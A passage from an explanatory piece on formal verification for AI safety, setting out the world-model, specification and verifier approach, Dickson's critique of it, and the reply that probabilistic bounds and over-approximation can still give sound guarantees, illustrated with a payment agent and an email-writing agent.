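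- a *verifier*, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

For the payment agent, the world model might include bank balances, bills and the chance that customers pay late. The specification might require the probability of running out of cash within a year to stay below 0.1%. A language model could propose a payment schedule and write the proof, and a small trusted program would check the proof. In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency started a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop this kind of approach.

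Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that formal verification won't give strong guarantees about the physical world. He thinks the most worrying threats are too complex to model, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions in enough detail. For example, a proof that an AI system won't help to cause a pandemic would seem to need a model of biology and human behaviour that nobody has.

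Dalrymple and colleagues allow the world model to be imperfect. It can include uncertainty, and the proof can bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. An over-approximation can also be sound without being detailed. To prove that the payment agent never spends more than €10,000 a day, a verifier needs a model of what the bank's software allows, but not of why customers pay late.

This reply works best when a system can affect the world only through a few well-understood channels. It is weaker for an agent that writes emails, because the harm depends on what the readers do. An unstructured model of the readers would probably rule out sending any email, and a structured model would need evidence that real people behave as it assumes.
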